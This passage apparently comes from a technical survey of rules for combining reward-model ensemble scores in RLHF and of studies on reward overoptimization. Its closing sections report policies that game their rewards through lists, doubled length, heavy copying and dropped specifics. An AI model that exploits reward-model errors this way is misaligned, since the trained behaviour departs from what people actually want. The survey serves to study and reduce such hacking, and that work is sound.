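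The truncated value is the best variance-penalized score obtainable by lowering some of the response's scores. Raising a score leaves those options available, so the value can't fall. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that this is the lowest value a monotone rule can give any list of scores if the rule matches the variance penalty wherever that penalty is monotone. Their rule is therefore the most cautious repair, and it is also the closest to the original penalty.

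In their example, the investor's holding of a risky asset shrank towards zero as the asset's best return rose. With the truncated penalty, the holding falls only from 2.08 times the investor's wealth to 1.84 and stays there, however high the best return goes.

An investor using the repaired penalty can also take larger risks. In another example, a second asset pays well when the first does badly. An investor using the ordinary penalty holds 1.66 of the first asset and 1.05 of the second, while one using the repaired penalty holds 4.30 and 3.04. In the worst case, the investor using the ordinary penalty ends with 98 percent of their starting wealth, and the one using the repaired penalty ends with 96 percent. The ordinary penalty looks more cautious partly because it counts good outcomes as risk.

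### The soft minimum and its two limits

The truncated penalty can also be described as letting an adversary choose how much weight each member's score gets. The adversary minimizes the weighted average score plus a term that penalizes unequal weights, and the response's value is that minimum. Any rule of this form is monotone. For any fixed weights, raising a score can't lower the total, so it can't lower the minimum either.

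Maccheroni and colleagues base the charge on the squares of the weights. Hahami and colleagues use β times the KL divergence from equal weights, and the result is the soft minimum:

−β log((exp(−R_1/β) + … + exp(−R_k/β))/k)

The adversary does best by weighting each member in proportion to exp(−R_i/β). At β = 1, A's four low scores each get almost 25 percent of the weight and its high score gets 0.5 percent, which gives a value of 0.22. For E, the member that flagged the response gets 93 percent of the weight, and the value is 1.54. Every weight is positive, so raising any score raises the value, though sometimes by very little.

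Hahami and colleagues arrive at this formula by asking what single number should replace an uncertain reward in KL-penalized training. They get two answers. The first treats exp(R/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. This gives β log of the average of exp(R_i/β), which is never below the mean reward. A would get 2.46, so uncertainty would raise its score. The second adds the adversary and gives the soft minimum, which they recommend for preventing reward hacking.

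Suppose a developer trained a separate policy against each ensemble member at β = 1. Before normalization, four of these policies would leave A's probability unchanged and the fifth would multiply it by exp(4), or about 55. A single policy trained on the optimistic value would multiply it by the arithmetic mean of those five factors, 11.7. Training on the mean score would use the geometric mean, 2.2, and training on the soft minimum would use the harmonic mean, 1.2.

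As β grows, the adversary's charge becomes prohibitive and the soft minimum approaches the mean. As β shrinks, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the soft minimum approaches the minimum. Between these limits, Hahami and colleagues expand the formula as a series:

m − s²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here κ₃ measures skewness and κ₄ the weight of the tails. For a Gaussian belief, every term after the second is zero, which leaves exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty had been separate heuristics, and this derivation shows the assumptions about uncertainty behind each one.

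The soft minimum is never more than β log k above the lowest score, where k is the number of ensemble members. With five members and a KL coefficient of 0.01, using that coefficient as β would put the soft minimum at most 0.016 above the minimum, making the two almost identical. A developer who wants something between the mean and the minimum would need a larger β in the soft minimum than in the KL penalty, and Hahami and colleagues allow the two values to differ.

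### The case for the Gaussian approximation

Hahami and colleagues derive the exact formula but recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. The table compares the soft minimum with their recommended approximation, which computes the variance by dividing by k − 1.

| β | A: soft minimum | A: approximation | E: soft minimum | E: approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
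| 1 | 0.22 | −0.80 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −15.20 | 0.16 | −12.80 |

The approximation is good when the scores differ by much less than β. It also works well for E at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it gives values far below zero to responses that no member scored below zero. The same failure occurs in the ten-member example of Hahami and colleagues.

They defend the recommendation on statistical grounds. If the members are a small sample from a wider belief, the soft minimum of the sample is too high on average. This bias can be large. For a Gaussian belief with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the exact formula subtracts 0.5 from the mean. The lowest of five draws is on average only 0.12 below the mean, so the soft minimum of five scores can't subtract more than that on average. But the missing 0.38 comes from rewards around ten standard deviations below the mean, where only the Gaussian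 assumption supports the approximation.

Their next concern is that a single low score can dominate the soft minimum when β is small. The approximation is more sensitive to such a score. Lowering one member's score by a small amount lowers the soft minimum by no more than that amount, but lowering E's flagging score lowers the approximation at β = 0.1 by about eight times that amount.

Their remaining reason, that skewness and tail weight are hard to estimate from a few scores, is a good argument against adding more terms of the series. For A at β = 1, the totals after one to five terms are 0.80, −0.48, 0.54, 0.48 and −0.28 (dividing by k), and the series does not converge to the true value of 0.22. But one can compute the soft minimum directly from the scores, without estimating any of those terms. The approximation multiplies any error in the variance by 1/(2β), which is 50 at β = 0.01.

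The recommendation makes more sense for a reward model that produces a Gaussian distribution over each response's reward. Hahami and colleagues describe one such design, which places a probability distribution over the weights of the model's last layer. The variance penalty is exact for a Gaussian, and the variance doesn't have to be estimated from a small sample. For an ensemble, the soft minimum is the safer default because it matches the approximation when the members' scores are close together and stays within their range when they aren't.

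### What each rule gives up

The next table lists the values for A and E before and after their high scores (one for A, four for E) rise from 4 to 100.

| Rule | A | A with 100 | E | E with 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −0.48 | −780 | 1.92 | −720 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, λ = 1 | −0.80 | −20 | 1.60 | 40 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 20 | 3.20 | 80 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
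| Second-lowest score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| Average of lowest two | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| Lower of two draws (mean minus Gini deviation) | 0.16 | 4 | 2.56 | 64 |
| Lowest of three draws | 0.03 | 0.80 | 2.05 | 51 |
| Mean minus downside absolute deviation | 0.16 | 4 | 2.56 | 64 |
| Mean minus downside standard deviation | 0.08 | 2.1 | 1.77 | 44 |
| Truncated variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.92 | 2 |
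| Soft minimum, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.54 | 1.61 |

All the monotone rules rank A above B, which every member scores at −0.3. The rules differ in how much influence they give a single member.

Under the minimum, the soft minimum and the truncated variance penalty, one member's low score limits the combined score, however high the other scores are. Under the truncated penalty, a response that one member scores at 0 can never beat a response that all five members score at 2, even if the other four score the first response at 100. This limit is useful when a lone low score usually reflects a real fault and harmful when it is usually a mistake. A developer can loosen the limit by raising β or lowering λ.

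The downside penalties and the random-draw rules give no single member a veto, but they leave more room for exploitation. They reduce the gain from exploiting one member by a fixed proportion, whereas the soft minimum and the truncated penalty cap it. If a policy finds a way to make one faulty member return 100, the lower-of-two rule gives the response a 4, which is a fifth of what the mean gives but may still be enough to win.

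Averaging the lowest two scores gives no reward for exploiting one member and gives each member only a partial veto. But it doesn't distinguish between a response that three members score highly and one that those three score just above the other two scores. Similarly, the truncated penalty doesn't distinguish between scores above its cap. This matters most during reinforcement learning, where a policy gets no signal to make improvements that don't change the combined score.

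The rules also differ in how hard they are to tune. Doubling every score doubles the value under the minimum, the averages of low scores, the random-draw rules and the downside penalties, so their rankings don't change and one setting works on any scale. To keep its rankings, the soft minimum needs β doubled as well, and the truncated variance penalty needs λ halved. Luo and colleagues count needing no such adjustment as an advantage of the Gini deviation over the variance.

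Under a monotone rule, the arbitrary constants in members' scores can't cause a memberwise dominance violation, but under the minimum they can hide an improvement. Suppose two members score response B at (−2, 2) and response A at (−2, 3). The minimum is −2 for both, so A's higher score from the second member doesn't count. If we add 4 to the first member's scores and subtract 4 from the second's, the scores become (2, −2) and (2, −1), and A wins by 1. Of the rules in the table, only the mean gives a ranking that these constants can't affect, since adding a constant to one member's scores shifts every response's mean by the same amount.

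## Scoring each response or scoring the whole policy

A monotone rule never ranks a dominated response above the one that dominates it. But a language model answers many prompts, and applying such a rule to each response separately can produce a policy that every ensemble member scores lower than another available policy.

Suppose an ensemble has two members and the policy has to answer two prompts. For each prompt, it can give a response the members disagree about or one they agree about.

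| | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Prompt 2 | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Total | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

The minimum rule gives each disputed response a 0 and each agreed response a 1, so it picks the agreed response both times. Each member's total is then 2, but it would have been 3 if the rule had picked the disputed response both times.

The variance penalty leads to the same choice at λ = 0.5. Each disputed response has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so its penalized score is 0.375, which is below 1. The soft minimum at β = 1 gives each disputed response 0.64, and the lower-of-two rule gives it 0.75.

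Any rule that treats ensemble members alike and penalizes disagreement can make this mistake. Such a rule must sometimes prefer a response Y to a response X with a higher mean score, since otherwise it would just rank by the mean. Suppose there are k members and k prompts, and each prompt offers a pair of responses with the same scores as X and Y, except that the scores shift by one member from each prompt to the next. The rule picks the response like Y on every prompt. Yet each member's total score for the responses like X is k times X's mean, which is higher than its total for the responses like Y.

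The loss can be large. Response E from the previous section had four scores of 4 and one of 0. Suppose each of five prompts has a response like E, with the 0 coming from a different member each time. Each prompt also has an alternative that every member scores at 1. The minimum rule picks the alternative all five times, so every member's total is 5, whereas picking the responses like E would have made it 16.

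In the two-prompt example, the minimum rule scores prompt 1 as if the second member were right and prompt 2 as if the first member were right. If either member is right about both prompts, the disputed responses gain 2 on one prompt and lose 1 on the other. The rule counts the full possible loss on each prompt but not the gain that would come with it on the other prompt.

How much scoring each response over-penalizes the policy depends on how the members' errors correlate across prompts. Suppose the standard deviation across members is s on every prompt, so a standard-deviation penalty subtracts λs from each response. If the members' deviations are independent across prompts, the standard deviation of their average scores over n prompts is about s/√n. With 100 prompts, the correct penalty for the policy is then a tenth of the penalty for each response. If each member's deviation is the same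 on every prompt, nothing cancels and the two penalties are equal.

### Combining the members' totals

The developer can instead average each member's scores before combining them. For each member i, the developer computes the policy's expected score J_i(π), the average of R_i(x, y) over prompts and the policy's responses. A monotone rule then combines J_1, …, J_k. In the example, the averages are (1.5, 1.5) for the disputed responses and (1, 1) for the agreed ones, so the minimum rule now picks the disputed responses.

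If every ensemble member rates one policy at least as high as another, the first policy's combined value is also at least as high. Replacing a response with one that dominates it therefore cannot lower the policy's combined value, because it cannot lower any member's average.

The combining rule still has to be monotone. With only one prompt, penalizing the variance of the averages reproduces the opening example exactly. With many prompts, the members' averages are usually closer together than their scores on individual responses, so violations should be rarer, but they can still occur if one member gives high scores throughout.

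The soft minimum shows what changes. In the derivation by Hahami and colleagues, the adversary can choose new weights for the members at every response. If it must choose one set of weights for the whole policy, the value becomes

−β log((exp(−J_1/β) + … + exp(−J_k/β))/k)

To train against this, a developer could estimate each member's average score J_i on a batch of responses, weight member i in proportion to exp(−J_i/β), and score every response by the weighted average of the members' scores. The members that rate the policy lowest get the most weight. Because no weight is negative, a dominated response never scores higher than the response that dominates it.

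A response's value now depends on what the policy does on other prompts. If a policy that gives the agreed response on both prompts switches only on prompt 1, its average scores go from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), so the minimum falls to 0.5. If it switches on both prompts, the minimum rises to 1.5. Averaging can also raise the minimum within a single prompt. A policy that chooses with equal probability between responses scored (3, 0) and (0, 3) has expected scores of (1.5, 1.5), even though one ensemble member gives each response a 0.

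Offline reinforcement learning has a close parallel. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) object to methods that compute a separate lower bound for every situation and action. For each policy, they take all the value functions that fit the recorded data and find the lowest value that any of them predicts at the starting point. They then choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Each value function has to be consistent from one step to the next, so the lower bound can't combine the worst parts of several incompatible ones. In problems with linear structure and few actions, their method needs less data than an earlier method based on separate penalties, by a factor of up to the number of features. This version is too slow to run in practice, and the faster version they propose has a slightly weaker guarantee.

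### A reference policy as the baseline

Averaging does not remove the arbitrary constants in the members' scores. If we subtract 4 from all of the first member's scores in the two-prompt example, the disputed responses average (−2.5, 1.5) and the agreed ones (−3, 1). The policy that gives the disputed response on prompt 1 and the agreed response on prompt 2 averages (−2, 0.5), and the minimum rule now ranks it highest. The first member's average is always the lower of the two, so the rule ranks policies by that member's average alone.

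Subtracting each member's average score for a reference policy fixes this. If the reference policy gives the agreed responses, the members' gains are (0.5, 0.5) for both disputed responses and (1, −0.5) for the mixed policy, regardless of the members' constants. The rule picks the disputed responses again. The constants cancel even if they differ from prompt to prompt, provided the reference responses answer the same prompts.

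The baseline also guarantees that a policy that maximizes the lowest gain is at least as good as the reference policy if one of the members is right. The reference policy has a gain of zero under every member, so the new policy cannot have a negative gain under any of them.

Uncertainty about a gain can be much smaller than uncertainty about a score, because preference data only measure differences. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) measures how much the data reveal by the difference between the two responses in each comparison. It proves that, for any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which choosing the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy's reward by at least 0.1 on average. A pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the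 number of comparisons, if the data cover the good responses well enough.

### Adversarial policy optimization

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, which applies pessimism to a whole policy without training an ensemble. It uses the fact that a reward model's last step is linear. The model turns a prompt x and response y into a list of numbers, the embedding e(x, y), and the score is w·e(x, y), where w is a list of weights learned from the preference data.

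AdvPO places all the uncertainty in w. It treats all weights within distance ρ of the estimate ŵ as possible. A matrix V summarizes the embeddings in the preference data, and distance counts for more in directions where the data contain many of them. AdvPO then trains the policy to maximize its gain over a set of reference responses, minus the usual KL penalty, computing the gain with whichever of these weights make it smallest.

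Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The smallest gain is

ŵ·g − ρ√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

A per-response method would instead subtract ρ√(eᵀV⁻¹e) from each response's score and then average the penalized scores. AdvPO averages the embeddings first, so opposite movements cancel before it computes the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is never more pessimistic than the per-response one, because the length of an average vector is at most the average length of the vectors.

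During training, each response's score falls by an amount proportional to eᵀV⁻¹g. A response loses reward if it moves further in an uncertain direction that the policy as a whole has already taken, and gains reward if it moves back.

AdvPO is monotone if we treat every possible set of weights as an ensemble member. It is then the minimum rule applied to whole policies, so if every possible set of weights scores one policy above another, AdvPO does too (leaving aside the KL penalty). The per-response version is also monotone, since it gives each response its lowest score across the same sets of weights, but it can still make the two-prompt mistake.

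AdvPO builds the matrix V from single responses, not from the differences between responses that Zhu and colleagues use. As a result, a feature that both responses share in every comparison counts as well measured, even though the comparisons give no information about its weight. The feature drops out of g if the reference responses have it to the same degree as the policy's responses, but if the policy has learned to use it more, AdvPO will be too confident.

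Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO with 7-billion-parameter models on two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders. If its two answers conflicted or it called a tie, three people judged the pair. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

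| AdvPO's opponent | Anthropic HH, 200 prompts | TL;DR, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
| The same with reference responses | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| Per-response penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Per-response penalty, three-member ensemble | 43% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

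The third row comes closest to testing policy-level against per-response caution, and AdvPO does better on both datasets. But AdvPO also had reference responses, and the last row suggests that these mattered a great deal. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat its own version without them by 57 points and the per-response penalty by only 37. Averaging over the policy may therefore have helped little without reference responses, though Zhang and colleagues do not compare those two opponents directly. Also on TL;DR, AdvPO led ordinary training with reference responses by 55 to 39, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

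The way they chose the final models also favoured AdvPO. For ordinary training, they kept the version with the highest learned reward, which is the quantity that overoptimization inflates. With AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) later used the same objective, a worst case over a confidence region for a linear reward model's weights, to justify its regularization penalty.

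### A KL penalty weighted by variance

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, also begin with the whole policy. They assume that each estimated reward is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²(x, y). If d(x, y) is the change in how often a prompt and response occur together under the new policy, the estimated gain over the reference has a noise variance of

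sum of σ²(x, y) d(x, y)²

They propose subtracting λ times the square root of this from the estimated gain. The reference policy therefore serves as a baseline, and independent errors on different prompts partly cancel. Suppose n prompts are like those in the opening table and the reference policy gives the agreed responses. Switching to the disputed ones gains 0.5 per prompt, with a noise standard deviation of 1.5/√n. At λ = 0.5, the switch slightly lowers the objective with two prompts and raises it with three or more. The objective uses only the size of each disagreement, so it doesn't account for the two members' disagreements cancelling exactly.

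The objective is not monotone if the variance comes from an ensemble. In the first section's opening example, switching from B to A has an estimated gain of 1.1 and a noise standard deviation of 1.6. The switch lowers the objective when λ is above 0.69, even though every ensemble member scores A higher than B.

A guarantee for every policy training might choose also requires a very large λ. According to Banerjee and Gopalan's proof, λ must grow with the square root of the number of prompt–response pairs, reaching about 55 for 1,000 pairs at 95 percent confidence. Their theorem mistakenly inverts a fraction, so the confidence it gives falls as λ rises.

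In their experiments, they instead multiply each response's KL penalty by its variance, so moving towards a response the reward models disagree on is penalized more. (Their formula for the adjusted reward uses the standard deviation.) Because this penalty applies to each response separately, disagreements on different prompts no longer cancel.

Banerjee and Gopalan state that the best policy under the variance-weighted charge is proportional to π_ref exp(R̂/(βσ²)), where R̂ is the estimated reward. This can't be right when variances differ, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt would change the policy. Solving the problem with the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 gives

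log(π/π_ref) = (R̂ − c)/(βσ²) − 1

where c is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up.

The corrected policy isn't monotone either. Suppose the alternative is B, which all five members score at −0.3. B has no variance, so c is −0.3 as long as B keeps some probability. Raising the fifth score in (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) to 4 increases the mean from 0.2 to 0.8 and the variance from 0.16 to 2.56. The ratio (R̂ − c)/σ² then falls from 3.1 to 0.43, so the policy gives the response less probability.

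Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens. Their ensemble had ten members that shared everything except the last layer. They trained each policy on one member's score and scored the results with a larger reward model. The last column below gives an estimate of how many policies did worse than the untrained model's average, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed.

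| Policies per method | KL penalty | Mean score | Variance | Estimated share below the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.060 | 27% |
| 40 | Variance-weighted | 0.22 | 0.012 | 39% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 0.43 | 0.038 | 8% |
| 100 | Variance-weighted | 0.41 | 0.016 | 2% |

The variance-weighted penalty made the results more consistent in both experiments. The method is meant to make training less likely to leave the model worse than it started, but only the larger experiment supports that. In the smaller one, the average improvement was so slight that more policies probably fell below the starting point, despite the narrower spread. The method's mean score nearly doubled between the two experiments, far more than chance differences among policies would explain, so something other than the number of policies probably changed.

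### Pessimism at inference time

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply pessimism to the distribution of responses to a single prompt. They assume that the reward model's average squared error on responses sampled from the language model, π_ref, is ε², and that nobody knows which responses have the errors. The reward model's expected error on responses from a policy π is then at most √(Cε²), where C is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. C is large for a policy that favours responses that are rare under π_ref. For best-of-n, their upper bound on the loss includes a term √(nε²), which grows with n.

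Their method draws n responses and finds a threshold c at which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) is 1. It then goes through another set of responses and accepts each one with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds c. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows. Raising a response's score never lowers its chance of selection, so the method is monotone in the score. But if the score comes from an ensemble with a variance penalty, the method will preserve any mistaken ranking.

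Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n at n = 8,192, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single response, while their method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and their method by 12.4 percent. They used the best β for each case and note that many differences are not statistically significant.

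Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it restrains every unusual response equally, including those the reward model probably scores correctly. They therefore subtract a separate penalty from each response. Their objection is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that policy-level caution is milder. The proof compares two ways of using the same uncertainty estimate, whereas Huang and colleagues have no estimate for individual responses and must allow for the worst arrangement of errors.

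### The case for caution about each response

Suppose one ensemble member scores a new policy's responses 1 point higher on 99 prompts and 50 points lower on the hundredth. That member's average still rises by 0.49, so a policy-level rule may accept the change, even though the user who receives the worse response gains nothing from the other users' improvements.

Preference training measures extreme harm poorly. A score gap of 5 already predicts that annotators will choose the worse response less than 1 percent of the time, so comparisons barely distinguish a bad response from a disastrous one. Dangerous medical advice may therefore score only a few points below an ordinary answer, and a policy-level average will let small improvements in other responses outweigh it. Accepting that tradeoff could be right if the scores measured harm accurately.

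Best-of-n selection on one prompt doesn't affect the responses to other prompts, so per-response bounds suit it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound.

Another reason is that the members' errors may share a cause. Suppose the disputed responses in the two-prompt example are unlike anything in the preference data, and both members overrate such responses by 1 on average. Their true average is then 0.5 instead of the estimated 1.5, and the agreed responses are better. Averaging over prompts removed the disagreement, which was the only sign of this error. A per-response penalty would have chosen the agreed responses, but only because the disputed ones happened to be overrated.

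Optimization can also prevent errors from cancelling. Errors cancel across prompts for a policy chosen in advance, but best-of-n chooses responses partly because their errors are positive. If 16 candidates are equally good and their mean scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is too high by 1.8 on average. This bias is expected on every prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce it. A per-response penalty can help if it is larger for candidates with less reliable scores.

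### How optimization magnifies a wrong ranking

Suppose the language model can give response A, which the five ensemble members score at (0, 0, 0, 0, 4), or response F, which they all score at 0. Response A dominates F, but with the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, A scores −0.48 and F scores 0.

Best-of-n returns F whenever F and the response that dominates it are the two leading candidates, even if their scores differ by only 0.001. A larger n makes a rare dominated response more likely to be sampled. If F makes up 1 percent of the model's responses, the chance that it appears is 15 percent with 16 samples and over 99 percent with 512.

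With a KL penalty, training multiplies the odds of F over A by exp(gap/β), so the size of the gap matters. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.48 multiplies the odds by exp(4.8), or about 121. If the reference policy gave the two responses equally often, the trained policy gives A less than 1 percent of the time. If the reference policy gave A 99 times as often as F, the trained policy gives F slightly more often than A. Training on the mean score would instead have multiplied the odds of A over F by about 3,000.

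A weaker KL penalty makes the error worse. At β = 0.01, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 7 × 10²⁰, so the reference policy has practically no influence on the choice. Huang and colleagues' method doesn't correct the error either. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, its threshold lies above A's penalized score, so it never selects A.

Reinforcement learning can also find responses that were absent from the initial samples. If an edit to A lowers the fifth member's score from 4 to 1.25 and changes nothing else, the penalized score rises from −0.48 to 0.125. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the edited version's odds relative to A by more than 400. If only the fifth member detected a real improvement, the policy will learn to remove most of that improvement.

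The two-prompt mistake grows in the same way, even with a monotone rule. When the developer applies the minimum rule to each response, the agreed response leads by 1 on both prompts. At β = 0.1, that lead multiplies its odds by about 22,000. If both responses are equally likely under the reference policy, applying the minimum to the members' averages instead makes the disputed response about 148 times as likely as the agreed one.

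## What experiments with penalized ensembles found

Experiments on disagreement penalties mostly test whether true quality holds up under strong optimization. Two studies from 2023 both found that ensembles beat single reward models, but their results differed on whether penalizing disagreement improves on a plain average and whether ensembles stop overoptimization. Later work has tried larger models and ensembles that need less compute, but it hasn't settled either question. None of these studies reports how often a penalty ranked a dominated response above the one that dominates it, so that has to be worked out from the penalty strengths and the size of the disagreement.

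### The first test of the variance penalty

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters to generate two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better one. In some experiments they then flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each on these labels, and the models' preferences matched held-out labels 60 to 75 percent of the time.

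For best-of-n, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With flipped labels, the gold score rose and then fell under the mean rule, but it did not fall under the minimum rule or the variance penalty at λ = 0.5. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with flipped ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the reward score's zero lies. The next table uses win rates, which don't depend on the zero. It shows how often the gold model preferred an ensemble's output to that of a single reward model, with 25 percent of labels flipped.

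| Optimization | Size of each reward model | Mean rule | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging produced most of the gain. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the penalty beat the mean by 0.4 points, while win rates varied by about 1 point depending on which single model was the opponent. The penalty mattered more in reinforcement learning, where it added 7 or 8 points. With the smallest reward models, training on the mean was barely better than training on one model.

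The reinforcement learning runs lasted 3,000 steps and used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss in performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, which held the gold score well below what the ensembles reached. Extending the runs to 10,000 steps did not cause overoptimization to return.

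The results were not sensitive to λ. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, and going from four to five made little difference.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing a helpful dialogue. The third task was to write summaries that a source article supports. Their reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. For each task and size, they had 25 models, from which they built ensembles of five. The models in an ensemble came either from five different pretraining runs or from five fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model.

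Reward models from different pretraining runs exposed more of each other's errors than reward models from the same run. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those choices 2.63, and reward models from other runs gave them 2.35. An ensemble built from one pretraining run would detect less than half of the overestimation that a more varied one detects.

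A larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, then compared the selected summaries with the starting policy's. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, summaries selected by ensembles from different pretraining runs won 90 percent of comparisons, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles from one run and 85.3 percent for single models. The choice of rule mattered less. The next table gives the win rates for ensembles from different pretraining runs, with n = 64 for summaries, n = 32 for dialogue, and λ = 1 for the standard-deviation penalty.

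| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Median | Minimum | Standard-deviation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
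| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 79.7% |

The mean comes first in five of the six rows. In the other, which uses the smallest reward models on summaries, both cautious rules beat it by a point or less.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy at each of several KL coefficients β. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task, weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's score under every rule:

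| Reward used in training | Judge's score at β = 0.05 | Judge's score at β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| One pretraining run, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| One pretraining run, standard-deviation penalty | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Five pretraining runs, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five pretraining runs, standard-deviation penalty | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The penalty helped slightly in the less varied ensemble and did worse than the mean in the more varied one. Neither the penalty nor the mean prevented the decline. But with 3-billion-parameter reward models from different pretraining runs, the judge's score kept rising under both rules as β fell to 0.01.

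### Errors that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the trained policies' responses. In the preference data for the dialogue task, about 8 percent of responses contained a list, and the rate was almost the same for preferred and rejected responses. After training on the ensemble, the policy used a list in about half of its responses. Policies trained on individual ensemble members also used lists more often, and three of the five reached about the same rate.

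Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. The preference data for this task slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, but training increased both far beyond anything in the data. On the task that rewarded factual support, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which made them easier to support because they contained fewer specific claims.

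No rule based on the members' scores can catch these cases, because the members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this happens because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate the same way. A disagreement penalty could even encourage a shared error, since a long list that every member gives the same high score carries no penalty, while a good but unusual answer might.

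### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

In best-of-n sampling, both studies found a clear gain from ensembles and small differences between rules. Their results differed in reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues eliminated overoptimization with a small KL penalty, but Eisenstein and colleagues still found it.

The source of the labels is probably the main reason. Coste and colleagues used a gold model to label the preferences, then added errors by flipping labels at random. Random flips contain no pattern for all five members to learn, but human preferences contain faint patterns, such as a leaning towards longer summaries, that every reward model trained on them can pick up and exaggerate.

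The two studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues used the gold model as the judge, so any bias it shared with the learned models would have counted as quality. Their sample outputs show that a policy can earn a good gold score and still give flawed answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter, more readable answer, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge, a prompted language model that had not been trained on the preference data. Its ratings showed more reward hacking than those of the judge trained on that data.

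Training length may have contributed. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score along each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for a fixed 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient, roughly to convergence, which gave the policy more time to exploit the remaining errors.

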